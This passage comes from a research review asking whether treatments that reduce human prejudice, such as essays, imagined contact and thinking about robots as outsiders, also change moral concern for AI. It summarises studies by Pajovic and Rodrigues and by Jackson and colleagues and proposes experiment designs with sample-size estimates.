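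Participants also found the emulation story much less believable than the pig story (2.51 against 4.32 on a five-point scale). The treatment may have failed because readers who doubt that a digital copy of a brain can feel anything have trouble imagining its feelings. The same doubt may explain why people show less concern for digital humans in other experiments.

Attitudes seem to spread from one machine to others. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviews studies in which a friendly encounter with one robot improved attitudes to robots in general, though people who already disliked robots sometimes ended up with a worse opinion of all of them. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments on whether the actions of one AI or human assistant at work affect attitudes to the whole group. According to its subtitle, humans judge all AIs for the actions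 of one.

There is less evidence that concern spreads from living beings to machines. Manoli and Pauketat cite a 2016 study in which children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. But the dogs were not assigned at random, and families that keep dogs may differ in other ways. The children could also have treated the robot better because it resembled a dog, without having any general concern for artificial beings. Manoli and Pauketat call it an open question whether consideration for humans spills over to AIs.

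### Tackling one prejudice to reduce them all

If SDO produces several prejudices, reducing one might reduce the rest. Pajovic and Rodrigues (2023) made and tested this argument in *Generalized Prejudice Reduction*. They expected a treatment against racism, sexism or speciesism to lower SDO, and the lower SDO to reduce the other two prejudices.

Even if SDO causes racism, reducing racism may not lower SDO. Damp can make paint peel and mould grow, but repainting the wall will not remove the mould. For the treatment to work as Pajovic and Rodrigues propose, it must lower SDO itself, either directly or because becoming less racist makes people less fond of hierarchy. The roommate study gives some reason to think that months of contact can do this, though a short essay may not.

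In the experiment, 201 White American men read an essay and imagined the scene with their eyes closed. Depending on the group, the essay was about a Black man, a woman, a cow or, as a control, a neglected building. The first three essays showed the character defying a stereotype and hinted at wider oppression. Participants then wrote what they would do next and answered questionnaires on SDO, racism, sexism and speciesism.

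The table shows each group's difference from the control group, in points on seven-point scales. Negative numbers mean less prejudice or lower SDO. For the three prejudices, each figure is the published effect through SDO plus the effect that did not pass through it.

| Essay | Speciesism | Sexism | Racism | SDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Woman | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
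| Black man | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.41 | −0.17 |

Pajovic and Rodrigues found that no essay significantly affected the prejudice it targeted, the other prejudices or SDO. The three prejudices and SDO correlated strongly with one another, as in earlier surveys. They therefore found the correlations that the theory predicts, but not the changes.

The experiment does not show that transfer fails, because transfer can be tested only if the treatment first changes attitudes toward the group it targets. The groups were also small, at 43 to 56 people. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.57 standard deviations, and most brief treatments have smaller effects. The largest estimate, a fall of 0.41 points in racism after the essay about the Black man, has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points.

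Pajovic and Rodrigues suggest several reasons for the failure. The reading took less than a minute, and White American men already meet women and Black people in daily life, so imagined contact has less to add. They also cite a 2019 study by Auger and Amiot in which imagining contact with dogs and cows changed how people intended to behave towards the animals, but not their attitudes. In another experiment they describe, imagining contact with an illegal immigrant improved attitudes to legal immigrants, political refugees and Black people, but not to women. Pettigrew found the same limit for real contact.

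A treatment aimed at hierarchy or at prejudice in general would suit the argument better. *Tolerance by Surprise* notes that techniques for reducing prejudice against one group do not readily help other groups. It reports that thinking about unexpected combinations of social categories, such as a female bricklayer, reduced prejudice more generally and increased support for equality. If that result is sound, this exercise is more likely to affect attitudes to animals and AI than an essay about a single group.

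### Robots as a common outsider

Greater solidarity among humans could also come at the expense of machines. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue that differences between people seem smaller when people compare themselves with robots. A Christian and a Muslim disagree about God, for example, but both are made of flesh and blood. Thinking about robots should therefore make people feel closer to humanity as a whole, which Jackson and colleagues call panhumanism, and less prejudiced against other human groups.

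In a first survey of 181 Americans, people who were more anxious about robots showed slightly less prejudice against human groups, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25. A general wariness of strangers and strange things would produce the opposite pattern. Before running the regressions that followed, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from their answers. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it can also push correlations downwards, because someone who scores above their own average on one question must score below it on others.

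Five experiments followed:

| People | What drew attention to robots | Result for other human groups |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | An article about robots taking jobs, against one calling this a fad | Fewer groups rejected as neighbours (0.38 against 0.59 of four) |
| 599 | Rating a robot as well as human groups for roles such as doctor or son-in-law | Ratings 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
| 729 | Robots among the members of an imaginary community | Black members received $1.29 less than White ones, against $4.67 less without robots |
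| 583 | Writing about the robot workforce | No overall change in prejudice |
| 607 | A text and picture about robots spreading through society | Ratings 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

Jackson and colleagues combined their studies and estimated an average reduction in prejudice of 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. They found similar effects among White, Black and Hispanic Americans in the last experiment.

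Some of the designs leave other explanations open. People who have just considered a robot as a son-in-law may rate any human more generously because the robot has changed what they count as a low score. Participants in the last experiment read a text inviting them to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which comes close to suggesting the answer. The bonus experiment is harder to explain in these ways, since participants divided money among people of different races. The reduction in the gap between White and Black members was significant there, but the reduction for Asian members was not.

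The evidence for panhumanism as the mechanism is mixed. In the writing experiment, people who wrote about robots put themselves in the same category as one more human group, on average, than the others did, but their prejudice was unchanged. In the final experiment, panhumanism accounted for about 40% of the effect (2.1 of the 5.2 points). The rest either came from something else or reflects error in a one-question measure.

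Outside the laboratory, automation may have the opposite effect. Jackson and colleagues also found, in data from 37 countries, that those which automated fastest over 42 years had larger increases in prejudice, partly because unemployment rose. Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes research with similar findings. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz as evidence that negative attitudes to artificial entities can extend to human outgroups. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people unite when they see robots as a rival group but blame one another when they see automation only as competition for jobs. For example, a factory worker might feel closer to his immigrant colleagues if he works beside a humanoid robot, but blame them if automation has cut jobs at his plant.

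PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports five main experiments on whether AI that appears to have social and emotional abilities changes how human other people seem. The researchers worry that seeing AI and people as more alike could lower our view of people instead of raising our view of AI, much as comparing humans to animals improves views of animals less than comparing animals to humans does.

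If Jackson and colleagues are right about panhumanism, a campaign that reduced racism by stressing common humanity could leave machines further outside the moral circle. Their experiments do not show this, because they analysed attitudes to people, not moral concern for robots. Survey evidence so far gives the idea little support. In Pauketat and Anthis's 2022 study, people who identified more as global citizens tended to show slightly more concern for AI. Feeling close to all humans may therefore be compatible with caring about machines, at least when nobody has presented the machines as rivals.

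### A prejudice treatment with AI attitudes among its outcomes

The most direct test would give a random half of participants a treatment known to reduce prejudice against a human group, then measure everyone's attitudes to both that group and AI. The experiments discussed above either measured attitudes to human groups or animals but not to AI, or tried to change attitudes to AI directly. The test would also need to measure SDO, so that researchers could tell a treatment that failed to change SDO from one that changed it without affecting attitudes to AI.

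An experiment testing whether lowering social dominance orientation (SDO) also lowers substratism would probably have to be large. If a treatment lowered SDO by 0.2 standard deviations (an invented figure), and the whole correlation of 0.16 between SDO and substratism were causal, substratism would fall by 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 15,000 people in each group. If the treatment lowered SDO by 0.5 standard deviations, about 2,500 people per group would be enough. A smaller experiment could still detect a strong transfer through some other mechanism, but a null result from 200 people would mean very little.

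A treatment that stresses common humanity and one that attacks ranking in general might both reduce racism but have opposite effects on concern for AI. Comparing them would test Jackson and colleagues' ideas directly. Researchers could add a third treatment that argues that machines could have feelings, like the professor's video in the earlier robot experiments, to check that their questions can detect a change in attitudes to AI. They should also ask some participants only about AI, because someone who has just endorsed equality for immigrants may feel pressure to sound consistent.

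Existing studies could be adapted. Manfredi and colleagues (2026) plan to have 70 White university students talk over three days to an AI-powered digital assistant, which will appear as a Black person to some students and as a White person to others. They will measure attitudes between groups before and after. Questions about the moral standing of AI would be easy to add, but an increase in concern for AI could come simply from getting to know the assistant. A comparison group that spent the same three days talking to human partners would show whether friendlier attitudes to another race increase concern for AI without that acquaintance.
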